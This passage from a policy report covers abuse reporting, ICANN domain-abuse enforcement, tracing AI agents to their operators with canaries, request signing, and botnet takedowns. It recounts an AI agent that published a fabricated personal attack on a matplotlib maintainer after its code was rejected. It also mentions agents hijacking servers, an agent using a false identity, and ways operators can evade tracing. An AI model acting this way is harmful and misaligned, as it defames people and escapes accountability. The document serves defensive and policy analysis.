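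Spam is also easy to count. Blocklist companies keep email addresses that no real person uses, and anything that arrives there is almost certainly spam. Floods and mass scanning would be nearly as easy to recognise. Decoy software projects could catch agents that send unwanted code, but they would miss an agent that picks one real project and writes a plausible message to its maintainer.

Blocklists are also imprecise. They put pressure on a provider by hurting its innocent customers, and the GQ researchers found their addresses on one after a single test email. A list of cloud hosts whose agents misbehave would also block harmless services on the same machines, such as those that check whether a website is working. To limit this damage, the list could start with the most abused addresses and add the rest of a host's network only if the host ignored repeated complaints.

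## Abuse reports about infected machines and websites

A victim who sends an abuse report asks a network to deal with one customer, rather than putting pressure on the whole network as a blocklist does. The victim does not have to know who the customer is, because internet providers and hosting companies can usually match an address to an account. The victim only needs to find the right company and persuade it to act.

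For the museum, that would take four steps:

1. The museum's technician finds the address behind the flood in the server's log.
2. A public register called WHOIS shows which company holds that address, and usually lists an email address for complaints.
3. The technician writes to that company, giving the address, the times and a few lines from the log.
4. The company works out which customer was using the address at those times. It can forward the complaint, restrict the customer's connection or suspend the account.

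*Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) calls such a company an intermediary. It has a business relationship with the person responsible for the machine and can usually cut off their service. The right intermediary depends on where the harm comes from.

| Source of the harm | Who should get the report | What the recipient can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
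| An infected home computer | The customer's internet provider | Restrict the connection |
| A hacked website | The company that hosts it | Clean the site or suspend it |
| A website that criminals set up | The registrar that sold them the domain name | Suspend the name |
| A hosting company that ignores complaints | The company that supplies its bandwidth | Disconnect it |

Many reports are automated. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, sends network operators a daily list of infected machines on their networks. An average-sized provider can easily receive thousands of reports a day, and acting on them is mostly voluntary.

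### Experiments with hacked websites

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, tested whether abuse reports have any effect. Over two months in 2011, they took websites that the public had reported for spreading malware and randomly divided them into three groups. For each site in the first group, they sent a detailed report with evidence of the malware. For each site in the second, they sent a minimal report, and for the third group they sent nothing.

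After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 13% of those with no report. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Sites with a minimal report were cleaned at roughly the same rate as those with none, perhaps because the recipient had to find the malware without help. A second report from another source made no difference.

Hosting companies often hear that they should consider the reputation of whoever sends an abuse report. Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether hosts do this. The team followed 486 website addresses that the Asprox botnet had hijacked. For about half, it sent the same detailed report to both the host and the site's owner. Each report came from an unknown individual with a Gmail account, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware, an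 established anti-malware organisation. The botnet changed its methods during the experiment, so there are two sets of results.

| Sender | Clean after 16 days, first wave | Clean after 16 days, second wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report | 35% | 26% |
| Unknown individual | 70% | 49% |
| University | 65% | 44% |
| StopBadware | 81% | 48% |

Reports clearly helped, but the differences between senders could be due to chance. StopBadware's lead in the first wave rests on only 20 sites, and it disappeared in the second wave, when each sender had about 60. But the experiment varied only the name and address on the email. None of the accounts had a record of accurate reports, and many hosts give priority to reporters they have learned to trust. Still, a report from a small victim like the museum can work without a famous name on it.

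Fewer sites were clean in the second wave, when the botnet hid its malicious pages better. A host that checked the reported address might have seen only an error message, and evidence is much less useful if the recipient can't confirm it.

Hosts were also much easier to reach than owners. Of the 240 reports to site owners, 173 bounced, mostly because the owner had no mailbox for complaints. Only one report to a host bounced. But hosts' responses varied widely. All 14 infected sites at the hosting company InMotion were clean by the end, compared with 8 of 38 at OVH.

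Google is unusually well placed to reach website owners because many register their sites with it. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) studied 760,935 hijackings that Google had detected. Direct messages to owners raised the likelihood of a clean-up by more than 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. This was not a randomised trial, so part of the difference may be because careful owners are more likely to register. Google can also warn visitors away from an infected site, which gives the owner a strong reason to fix it.

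### Cutting off infected home devices

Besides sending a message, an internet provider can quarantine customers with infected devices. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European provider that did this when customers' cameras, storage drives or other devices were infected with Mirai, a program that recruits such devices into botnets.

A customer in quarantine could reach only 41 approved domains, including banks, webmail and security tools. Customers who tried to visit any other website saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could release themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, but lost that option after two quarantines within 30 days. They could also ask the provider's staff for help. Those who did nothing got their connection back after 30 days.

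The researchers randomly assigned newly reported customers to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to a control group that heard nothing for two weeks.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Email had no measurable effect. The control group did well because restarting a device removes Mirai, and people often switch their devices off. That left little room for email to help, and groups of 40 are too small to reveal a modest benefit. Quarantine made a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.036), with about seven more clean customers in a group of 40.

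The clean-up rates understate how much quarantine protects outsiders, because a device can hardly attack anyone as soon as it is quarantined, even if the customer then tries the wrong remedy. Many customers did, for instance by running antivirus software on a PC when the infected device was a different one. Even so, in an earlier study, only 5 of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined showed signs of infection again over the following five months.

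The provider reached only a small share of its infected customers. It relied on Shadowserver's reports, which covered about a tenth of the roughly 150 infected addresses that the researchers' sensors detected each day. It also never quarantined business customers or those of its cheaper brand. Infected business customers received no notice, and only 58% of them were clean after two weeks. Their median infection lasted 198 hours. Çetin and colleagues expect quarantine to spread slowly because providers have weak incentives to offer it.

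### Why companies act on reports or ignore them

The incentives are weak because, as with forged packets, an infected customer often does the provider no harm. Jhaveri and colleagues point to two pressures that also led providers to block port 25, blocklists and calls for help, and put the cost of each call at €8 to €16. They add two others:

- Laws in the United States, Canada, France and Germany protect a provider from liability for its customers' conduct, as long as it acts when someone notifies it.
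- A poor reputation can embarrass managers into spending more. When researchers privately showed Dutch providers how they ranked at cleaning up infections, the worst performer used the result to win a bigger budget, and it rose to the average.

In an experiment, Tang and colleagues tried to embarrass the networks that sent the most spam by publishing rankings of them. This cut spam by 15.9% but had no effect on the very worst networks. Some "bulletproof" hosting companies even advertise that they ignore abuse reports, because their criminal customers pay for that.

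In the mid-2000s, Finland's telecommunications regulator required the main internet providers to deal with known infections and built automated tools to tell them about each one. Finland became known for having the cleanest networks in the world. The requirement alone can't explain this, because Peterson and colleagues found similar rules on providers' responsibility in Lithuania, which had far worse results. The steady supply of reports may have mattered as much as the duty to act on them.

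### A duty to act on domain abuse

Registrars, which sell domain names, and registries, which run endings such as .com, must also take steps against abuse once they have good evidence of it. ICANN, the organisation that governs the domain name system, has enforced this duty through its contracts with them since 5 April 2024. According to ICANN's *New Report* (2024), the duty covers malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these.

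ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months. By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 and resolved more than 480, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). Those investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive domain names, or about 50 for each investigation. This figure does not show how far abuse has fallen overall, because criminals can buy new names.

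ICANN's strongest sanction is to end a registrar's accreditation, which a company needs to operate as an ICANN registrar. ICANN moves toward that sanction slowly. Its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) counts 463 investigations but only four formal breach notices between April 2024 and December 2025.

The registrar Trustname then received four such notices in one summer. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) calls it a "bulletproof" registrar and says ICANN had spent months trying to get it to act on phishing reports. On 27 August 2026, ICANN gave notice that it was ending Trustname's accreditation. CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026) dates the first breach notice to June and the end of the accreditation to 11 September.

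A willing company can act much faster. According to Identity Digital's *Anti-Abuse Report Q3 2026* (2026), the registry put 8,922 domains on temporary hold in three months, about 70% of them within 24 hours of receiving a report.

#### Useless and false reports

In the year to June 2026, ICANN closed 14,018 abuse complaints about registrars and sent only 475 of them, about 3%, to the registrar concerned, according to its monthly figures (ICANN, 2026). It rejected the rest as invalid. The abuse may still have been real, because ICANN checks only whether a complaint falls within its contracts.

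In April 2026, ICANN received a record 4,420 complaints, compared with a monthly average of 1,030 over the previous year. *Contractual Compliance Report* (Hedlund, 2026) says ICANN is contacting people who repeatedly submit large numbers of invalid or incomplete complaints, and is automating some of the processing. About nine in ten of April's complaints alleged trademark or copyright infringement, which the duty does not cover, though most also alleged something it does cover.

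The flood of complaints does not seem to have stopped ICANN from passing on the valid ones. It sent 36 to registrars in April and 45 in May, close to its monthly average of 40, even though it rejected 6,000 in May alone. A small company with one person reading complaints might not have coped as well.

False reports can also harm innocent customers. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Canali and colleagues sent 22 hosting companies complaints about harmless websites. Without any evidence, three companies suspended the account or told the customer that someone had hacked the site. Most hosts evidently check before they act, but someone who wanted to take a rival offline could keep sending complaints.

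ICANN is also considering an early proposal that would make a registrar check all of a customer's domains after a valid complaint about one of them, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026). ICANN's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026) notes that complaints and audits may miss some negligent registrars, so ICANN also plans to look for them itself.

### Reports about AI agents

Abuse reports should work well when the agent's operator is benign, perhaps better than they do for infected devices. The owner of an infected camera has to learn how to clean it, but an operator only has to stop a program. If the museum's complaint reaches the operator, the operator will probably stop the flood. If the operator doesn't read it, the hosting provider can suspend the account.

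The museum has an address to report, but when an agent posts a comment or submits code on GitHub, the project's maintainers see only a username. They have to complain to GitHub instead. Complaining to the platform can work very well, because it can remove both the account and the harmful material without identifying the operator. PyPI took down Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour without knowing that it came from one of Anthropic's tests.

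#### Addresses that many customers share

An IP address in a shared cloud is weaker evidence of who is behind an attack than a home IP address. One cloud address may serve many customers at once, or pass to a new customer within minutes. In the Hugging Face attack, Modal would have traced a report to another victim, the customer whose application the agents had hijacked. The report might still have deprived the agents of their base, but it would not have revealed who was running them.

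A report about a cloud address therefore has to give exact times, and the host has to record who was using the address when. Phishing has also moved onto shared platforms. CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* links nearly a third of the 29,300 signs of phishing it analyzed to hosting platforms. A registrar that suspended a platform's domain would take innocent customers offline too, so the platform has to remove the offending page. Similarly, only the cloud host or agent platform can identify the right customer.

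#### Reports that arrive too late

The fastest median cleanup time in Çetin and colleagues' quarantine experiment was 26 hours. In that time, the unwanted traffic to the museum's website would reach 130,000 requests. OpenAI's agents spread across Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. A prompt response to a report could still have shortened the worst run in AISI's test.

Cloud hosts could respond to floods much more quickly. A host's own traffic records show whether one of its machines is sending 5,000 requests an hour to the museum. Software could check them within minutes of a complaint and slow only the machine's traffic to the museum until a person reviewed the case. A mistake would inconvenience the customer for a few hours, which is much less harmful than a wrongful suspension.

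That safeguard matters more now that anyone can use an AI model to write a convincing complaint. Detail made reports effective in the experiments, but a model can invent a detailed attack, including log entries, in seconds. AISI's agent has already used a false identity to discredit a person who had warned about its code. Hosts should give most weight to claims they can check in their own records. This will help victims of floods and mass scanning more than victims of harassing emails, because the host usually cannot see what the emails say.

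The host would have to pay for these checks. ICANN can impose such costs on registrars because they need its accreditation, but cloud hosts and model providers do not depend on a comparable body.

#### No directory of model accounts

Suspending a cloud account may not stop a hostile operator, who can quickly rent another machine. Suspending the model account might disrupt the operator more, because the agent can't choose its next action without a model. But there is no directory where the museum can look up which company's model an agent is using, as it can look up an address's network in WHOIS.

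The museum could write to every large provider and ask each to search its logs for the museum's web address. If five providers had equal shares of the market, four of the five reports would go to the wrong company. Most of the complaints each provider handled would be about its competitors' customers, and it might soon start to ignore them. A way of matching victims' records with providers' logs, like the one Chocron and colleagues propose, would avoid much of that wasted effort.

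Neither approach helps if the agent uses an open-weight model on the operator's own or rented machines, but the museum can still complain to the network the traffic comes from. A hostile operator can then move to a bulletproof host, where nobody will act on the next complaint.

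## Tracing an agent to its operator: the matplotlib case and after

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He described the incident in four blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Shambaugh knew from the start that an agent had written the attack and knew its account name, but he couldn't find out who was running it. The agent kept working for another six days.

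The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an agent working on their own computers with little supervision. It used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to offer matplotlib a small speed improvement (Willison, 2026). The project had set that task aside for newcomers, and its policy requires a person who understands the change to be involved in any new code. Shambaugh rejected the code.

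The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as facts. It later apologised but left the post up. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog.

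The operator later explained that the agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. As far as anyone knows, the sandbox worked, but it did not protect Shambaugh. The separate accounts made his position worse because nothing the agent published carried the operator's name.

### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh collected the account's public activity on GitHub and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. This pattern makes it unlikely that a person was doing the work by hand. It doesn't show that the agent chose to attack him, because the operator could have sent it an instruction at any time.

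Most of the remaining evidence comes from the operator, who eventually came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. They usually answered its questions with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand. They also said that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally.

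The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when right, but none to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent. These estimates seem about right, though nobody could check the operator's statement, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their role.

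He thinks the answer makes little difference to victims. It matters more for tracing, which only a hostile operator would try to defeat.

### Nobody who could stop it

Shambaugh appealed to the operator on his blog and asked other OpenClaw users to check what their agents had been doing. He argued that no central party could shut such agents down, because the software already ran on hundreds of thousands of personal computers with a mix of commercial and open-weight models.

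| Who might have acted | What they could have done | What stood in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator | Stop the agent | Nobody knew who they were |
| GitHub | Suspend the account | The agent or its operator could have opened another |
| The model providers | Suspend the operator's model accounts | Nobody outside knew which providers the agent used |
| OpenClaw's developers | Very little | The software ran on the operator's machine |

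Shambaugh is right that none of the companies could have switched the agent off, but GitHub could have stopped most of its known activity by suspending its account, because the agent published its code, comments and blog posts through GitHub's command-line tool. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted to keep a public record. A platform could stop an agent's activity there and keep the record by freezing the account and preserving its posts.

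The operator never explained why they left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and by his final post it was no longer active on GitHub. He had found a few clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

The model providers probably held the best evidence. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did, but each would have had an account linked to the activity it saw.

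### Marking what an agent reads

Chocron and colleagues designed their tracing protocol for this situation. An agent has to read to act, and if it uses a hosted model, much of what it reads ends up in the provider's logs under the operator's account. Somebody who controls a page or message the agent will read can therefore put a recognisable signal in it, called a canary, and ask the providers which account received it.

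Victims do not contact the providers themselves, which could swamp them with requests. An authorised body does it for them, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. A trace has four steps:

1. The authorised body places the canary where the agent will read it and records when the agent does so.
2. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
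3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks the ones that match.
4. The provider investigates the matching accounts. It can warn the operator, slow or suspend the account, or hand over details through a legal process.

Placing the canary is easy if the agent answers messages, because the authorised body can write to it. If the agent chooses its own targets, somebody has to predict where it will go next. An agent working through a company's computers in order will probably reach the next one, so investigators could leave a marked file there, with an alarm that records when the agent opens it. If they guess wrong, they learn nothing, but they also don't accuse anyone.

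#### Codes for careless operators

The simplest canary is a distinctive string of characters, such as an invented reference number in a support message. Chocron and colleagues call this a lexical canary. The provider finds it with an ordinary text search.

In the researchers' tests with no deliberate evasion, the search recovered every code they had put into a conversation or a server's response. Getting the code to the model is harder, because agents often strip or summarise web pages first. When another language model extracted the text, codes in the best visible placements still got through more than 60% of the time. Codes in file names and visible text generally survived filtering better than those in hidden parts of the page.

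A hostile operator can defeat codes by having a program reword everything before it reaches the hosted model, which removes the codes but keeps the meaning.

#### Properties of meaning for hostile operators

For such operators, the protocol uses semantic canaries, which are properties of the content rather than exact words. In a conversation, the canary might be that the caller sounds angry or keeps returning to a certain topic. On a web page, it might be the layout or the writing style.

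A single property, such as anger, cannot identify a caller because many callers share it. The authorised body therefore draws a secret combination of *k* properties from a list of *n*, and the provider reports any session in which its software detects at least *m* of those *k*. The operator may know the whole list but does not know which properties the body drew.

If five properties are drawn from a list of 30 and three are needed for a match, the operator escapes only by having removed at least three of the five. Under Chocron and colleagues' formula, an operator who removes 10 of the 30 has a 19% chance of escaping. Removing 15 raises that to 50%, and escape is certain only if the operator removes at least 28. The properties are meant to carry information the agent needs, so removing them should also make the agent worse at its task.

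The team tested this with synthetic conversations, stored web pages and custom hacking exercises. Each test drew five properties. "Rephrasing" means the operator rewrote everything without knowing the list, and "targeted rewriting" means the operator knew the list and replaced every listed property it found.

| Content | Needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked content wrongly matched |
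| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rephrasing barely weakens the method, but targeted rewriting nearly defeats it in conversations. Conversations are more vulnerable because a short message may express a property only once, while a web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text. Marking nine properties made the marks much harder to remove from conversations. Targeted rewriting then lowered the share found from 100% to 84.7%, but it also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers.

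An operator could also discard anything that might be marked, but without knowing the secret combination, it would have to discard all content with enough properties from the full list. At strict settings, that meant 84.0% of ordinary conversations and 45.9% of ordinary web pages. A scam agent that ignored that many of its victims' conversations would earn little.

These losses may shrink as models improve. In the hacking exercises, a small open-weight model did both the hacking and the rewriting, and a stronger one might remove the signals while keeping more of the useful content. The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more text to analyze.

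#### False matches

Even a low rate of wrong matches can flag many unrelated sessions. If 100,000 sessions are active at a provider during the time window, a rate of 1.5% would put 1,500 unrelated sessions on the list with the responsible one. The strictest conversation setting that Chocron and colleagues highlight, which requires six of nine properties to match, has a rate of 0.20%. This setting would still list 200 unrelated sessions, and it finds the responsible one only 79% of the time.

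A second trace with a new secret combination would help. If false matches occurred independently, fewer than one innocent account would be expected to appear on both lists. The guilty account would appear on both about 62% of the time. But some customers' conversations naturally contain many of the properties and would keep matching, so the provider's staff would still have to read the sessions before acting. Chocron and colleagues also want a review before anyone acts on a match.

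#### What the search costs

The amount of work in a search depends on how many sessions are active in the time window, not on the size of the whole log. A provider that handled 2,000 calls a second would have to search 1.2 million calls for a ten-minute window, compared with about five billion for a month.

Searching for codes takes little compute, and the search time grew in proportion to the number of documents in a test of up to 13,000. Searching for properties takes more because a small classifier has to score every session. Providers could reduce this work by reusing the model's own internal signals, as some already do for safety checks, but they would have to store those signals until a request arrived. This option might therefore be unavailable if a complaint came late.

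### A trace from complaint to account

MJ Rathbun would have been a good candidate for tracing with a simple code if GitHub had been an authorised body and the large model providers had agreed to answer its requests. The operator had set the agent to check GitHub regularly for replies, and nothing suggests that they filtered what it read.

1. Shambaugh reports the attack to GitHub and links to the rejected code.
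2. GitHub posts a reply to the agent that includes an invented reference number, MPL-7K2Q-93XD. It shows that line only to the account crabby-rathbun.
3. The agent fetches the reply at 14:02. GitHub sends the number to five providers and asks them to search from 14:00 to 14:10.
4. Four providers find nothing. The fifth finds the number in six calls, all from one session under one account.
5. The provider's staff read the session, confirm that it belongs to MJ Rathbun, and tell the account holder to stop the agent. If nobody answers, they suspend the account.

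With staff on duty at both companies, this could take hours instead of six days. Hiding the number from everyone else is essential because the dispute attracted many readers, and anyone who asked a chatbot to summarise the page would otherwise have put the same number into the logs under their own name.

One match is enough to reach the operator, so their habit of switching models would not have prevented the trace. But it would have made a suspension less effective, because the agent could have carried on with another provider.

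If the agent had already gone quiet, GitHub could have skipped the second step. Any long, distinctive passage that the agent has read can serve as a code, so the providers could have searched their logs for a sentence from Shambaugh's comment rejecting the agent's pull request. This would work only if the providers had kept those logs and GitHub knew roughly when the agent read the comment.

The museum would have a harder time because a script is sending the flood of requests, and the pages the script downloads may never reach the model. The museum's best chance would be to put the code beside its opening hours, which the agent has to collect and may read when it checks its results.

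The protocol can trace agents that use open-weight models that a company hosts for its customers, but not agents whose operators run the models on their own machines. A match also identifies only an account, so if the operator has stolen someone's login, the trace leads to that person instead.

### Signing requests in advance

Tracing begins after somebody has complained. Agents could instead identify themselves on every visit. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are drafting a standard for this, called Web Bot Auth, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the August version.

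The company behind an agent creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent adds that address to each request, along with a signature made with the private key. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. It can then log, slow or block all traffic signed under that address.

This is more reliable than a program's self-reported name, which anyone can copy, and more precise than an IP address in a shared cloud.

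The museum can learn from a signature whom to complain to, but not who is responsible. Meunier and Major say explicitly that a signature does not show who operates an agent or whether the agent is benign. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes a company's own web crawler from an agent that acts for whichever user gave it a task. For the second kind, the company that signs has to work out which of its users was behind the visit.

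The signature may also be weak evidence in a dispute. The draft only requires it to cover the website's name, so anyone who sees one signed request can reuse the signature for other requests to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page it requests and the content it sends. If it doesn't, the signature would show that the agent had contacted the museum, but could not prove that it had sent 5,000 requests or posted a threat.

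#### Who identifies themselves now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven had published stable identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The index did not test the agents' behaviour, so some may disclose more than their developers document.

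Signing has spread somewhat further among tools the Index may not cover. According to tianpan.co's *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem* (2026), a personal blog, Cloudflare's programme for signed agents also included Block's agent Goose and the browser company Browserbase. Amazon built signing into a browser tool for agents so that the agents could skip the puzzles some sites use to block bots. Operators therefore have a selfish reason to sign, whereas internet providers never had one to filter forged packets.

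Alan Chan and colleagues went further in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) and proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as whom to contact if the system malfunctioned.

Shambaugh needed something like that. MJ Rathbun had already openly disclosed that it was an AI, and he would have learned nothing new from a signature under a web address that the operator had set up anonymously. Shambaugh has called for rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce that traceability.

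#### Privacy

A signature from a service with a million users reveals little about any one of them. But a person who runs their own agent under their own web address shows the same name to every site the agent visits, and those sites could compare their records. If every operator had to have an identifier, everyone would have that problem, including people who use an agent to read about an illness or look for a new job.

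Tracing is better in this respect because the operator's identity stays with the provider until somebody complains. In Chocron and colleagues' design, the provider runs the search internally, and the authorised body sees nothing from unrelated sessions. The provider also checks who is asking, limits the number of requests and keeps a record for auditors.

The protocol could still become a surveillance tool. A government could put a code in an article it disliked and ask which accounts had read it. The safeguards would not stop this if the government counted as an authorised body, so providers would also need to demand evidence of harm before searching.

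#### Small operators

Signing is easy because Meunier and Major designed it so that an agent and a website need no prior relationship, and anyone with a web address can publish a key. Gaining websites' trust is harder. If large sites and the companies that screen their traffic admit only agents they recognise, they will turn away a student's new agent even if its signature is valid.

A fairer rule would let unknown signed agents in at a low request rate and raise the limit as they behaved well. The draft supports this because an operator can replace its keys while keeping the web address that identifies it to sites. But the draft provides no way for sites to share an agent's reputation, so a new agent would have to earn trust separately at each one. A shared blocklist would also need a separate system.

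#### Operators who do not sign

Signing is voluntary, and an operator with a bad reputation can abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

To refuse unsigned agents, a website must first distinguish them from people, whose browsers don't sign requests either. *FP-Agent* (2026) trained a classifier to do this from the way a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In a case study, the classifier detected all seven browsing agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. A site could use such a classifier to demand a signature only from visitors that behave like agents.

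This would not have helped against MJ Rathbun, which worked through a command-line tool and so produced no mouse movements. A hostile operator might also teach a browsing agent to imitate human movements.

| Method | What an outsider or investigator learns | How a hostile operator can avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed requests | Which web address vouches for the agent | Not signing, or changing the address |
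| An identifier tied to a verified operator | Who is responsible | Leaving it out, wherever sites allow that |
| Recognising behaviour | That the visitor is an agent, and perhaps which product | Imitating a person, or not using a browser |
| Tracing through provider logs | Which model account the agent uses | Running the model on their own machine |

Tracing is the only method in the table that can identify an operator who is hiding, as long as they use a hosted model. Signing would reduce the need to trace honest operators, because a victim who knows the company behind an agent doesn't have to ask every provider.

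### Complaint channels and shared alerts

Large model providers accept public reports of misuse, usually by email or online form. These channels suit someone who knows which chatbot produced something harmful. They are much less useful to someone in Shambaugh's position, who has an agent's public posts but doesn't know which model wrote them.

A victim would at least have only a few companies to ask. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Each of those companies could offer a form for submitting a passage the agent had read and the time it read it, which would give the provider something to search for. The form would not reveal the customer's identity to the victim, and the provider could ignore any report that matched nothing.

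Developers may be slow to answer. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies in the Index four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and four of the 30 provided substantive comments. A company might take a report of harm more seriously than a researcher's request for corrections.

Governments and companies have begun to discuss sharing alerts with one another. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as its first signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*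 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

The signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are much weaker. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadline and name no contact point.

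A working version could have helped Hugging Face find the source of the July attack sooner, since both it and OpenAI have signed the declaration. But the alerts would pass between governments and AI companies, and the declaration creates no channel for other victims. The confidential channels it promises whistleblowers are for people with concerns about systemic risks. An attack on one volunteer's reputation would probably not count as a serious incident either. Shambaugh would still have needed a company to take up his complaint, most obviously GitHub, whose owner, Microsoft, has signed.

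## Botnet takedowns: Conficker, Emotet and Qakbot

Complaints and traces deal with one machine or account at a time, which is too slow for a botnet that can contain hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers. Police and security companies therefore try to cut off all the machines at once from the criminals who control them. These takedowns have protected outsiders quickly, but the botnets often return because their creators are still free. A model provider can similarly cut off an agent by suspending its account, unless the agent runs on an open-weight model.

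### How a botnet gets its orders

Most botnet malware gets instructions from a command server, which might send it the text of a spam campaign, the address of a website to flood or a new program to install. The malware needs a network address or domain name to find the server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another and don't need a central server.

Defenders can break this arrangement in three ways:

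- They can seize the command servers. The machines stay infected but receive no orders, unless the criminals set up a new server that the malware can find.
- They can redirect the machines to a server of their own, called a sinkhole, by taking over the domain names or addresses that the malware contacts. The sinkhole gives no orders. It records which machines check in, so that internet providers can warn the owners.
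- They can send the machines a command that removes the malware. For this they need control of the channel that carries the orders.

### Conficker and the race for domain names

The Conficker worm began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how each infected machine generated 250 new domain names a day and tried to contact them. Defenders had to block all of these names every day, because the attackers needed to register only one to send the machines commands.

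Researchers worked out how Conficker generated its domain names and began buying them before the attackers could. Two versions of the worm were soon producing about 500 names a day together. According to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), buying them all would have cost thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future.

In January 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group. The registries could block domain names directly, so nobody had to buy them. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes the discovery on 4 March of a new version that would generate 50,000 names a day under 110 domain endings, starting on 1 April. Buying those names at the earlier price would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, so direct blocking became essential. The group had less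 than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries, and in its *Lessons Learned* (2010) it judged the effort largely successful.

The Conficker Working Group made small errors twice in March 2009, and each time the attackers installed a new version of the worm on part of the botnet. That version also had a peer-to-peer channel, which no registry could block. On 9 April, machines running the new version received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Nearly a million people bought it. In 2011, the FBI and police in other countries arrested several people linked to the scheme.

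Even so, the attackers lost most of the botnet and eventually abandoned it. The coalition's members had cooperated for the benefit of strangers, which internet providers have largely failed to do about forged packets. Their job was easier in one respect, because they needed the help of about a hundred registries, all of which ICANN could contact, while filtering forged packets takes action by tens of thousands of separate networks.

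#### The machines that stayed infected

Blocking the domain names cut off the orders but left the malware on the infected machines. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly the infections disappeared in 62 countries.

They first had to estimate how many machines lay behind the addresses in the records. Many German customers get a new internet address every day, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week. The researchers reduced this error by counting the different addresses they saw in each hour, and then fitted a curve to each country's figures. After the peak, the number of infected machines followed

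bots(*t*) = *H* × e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ))

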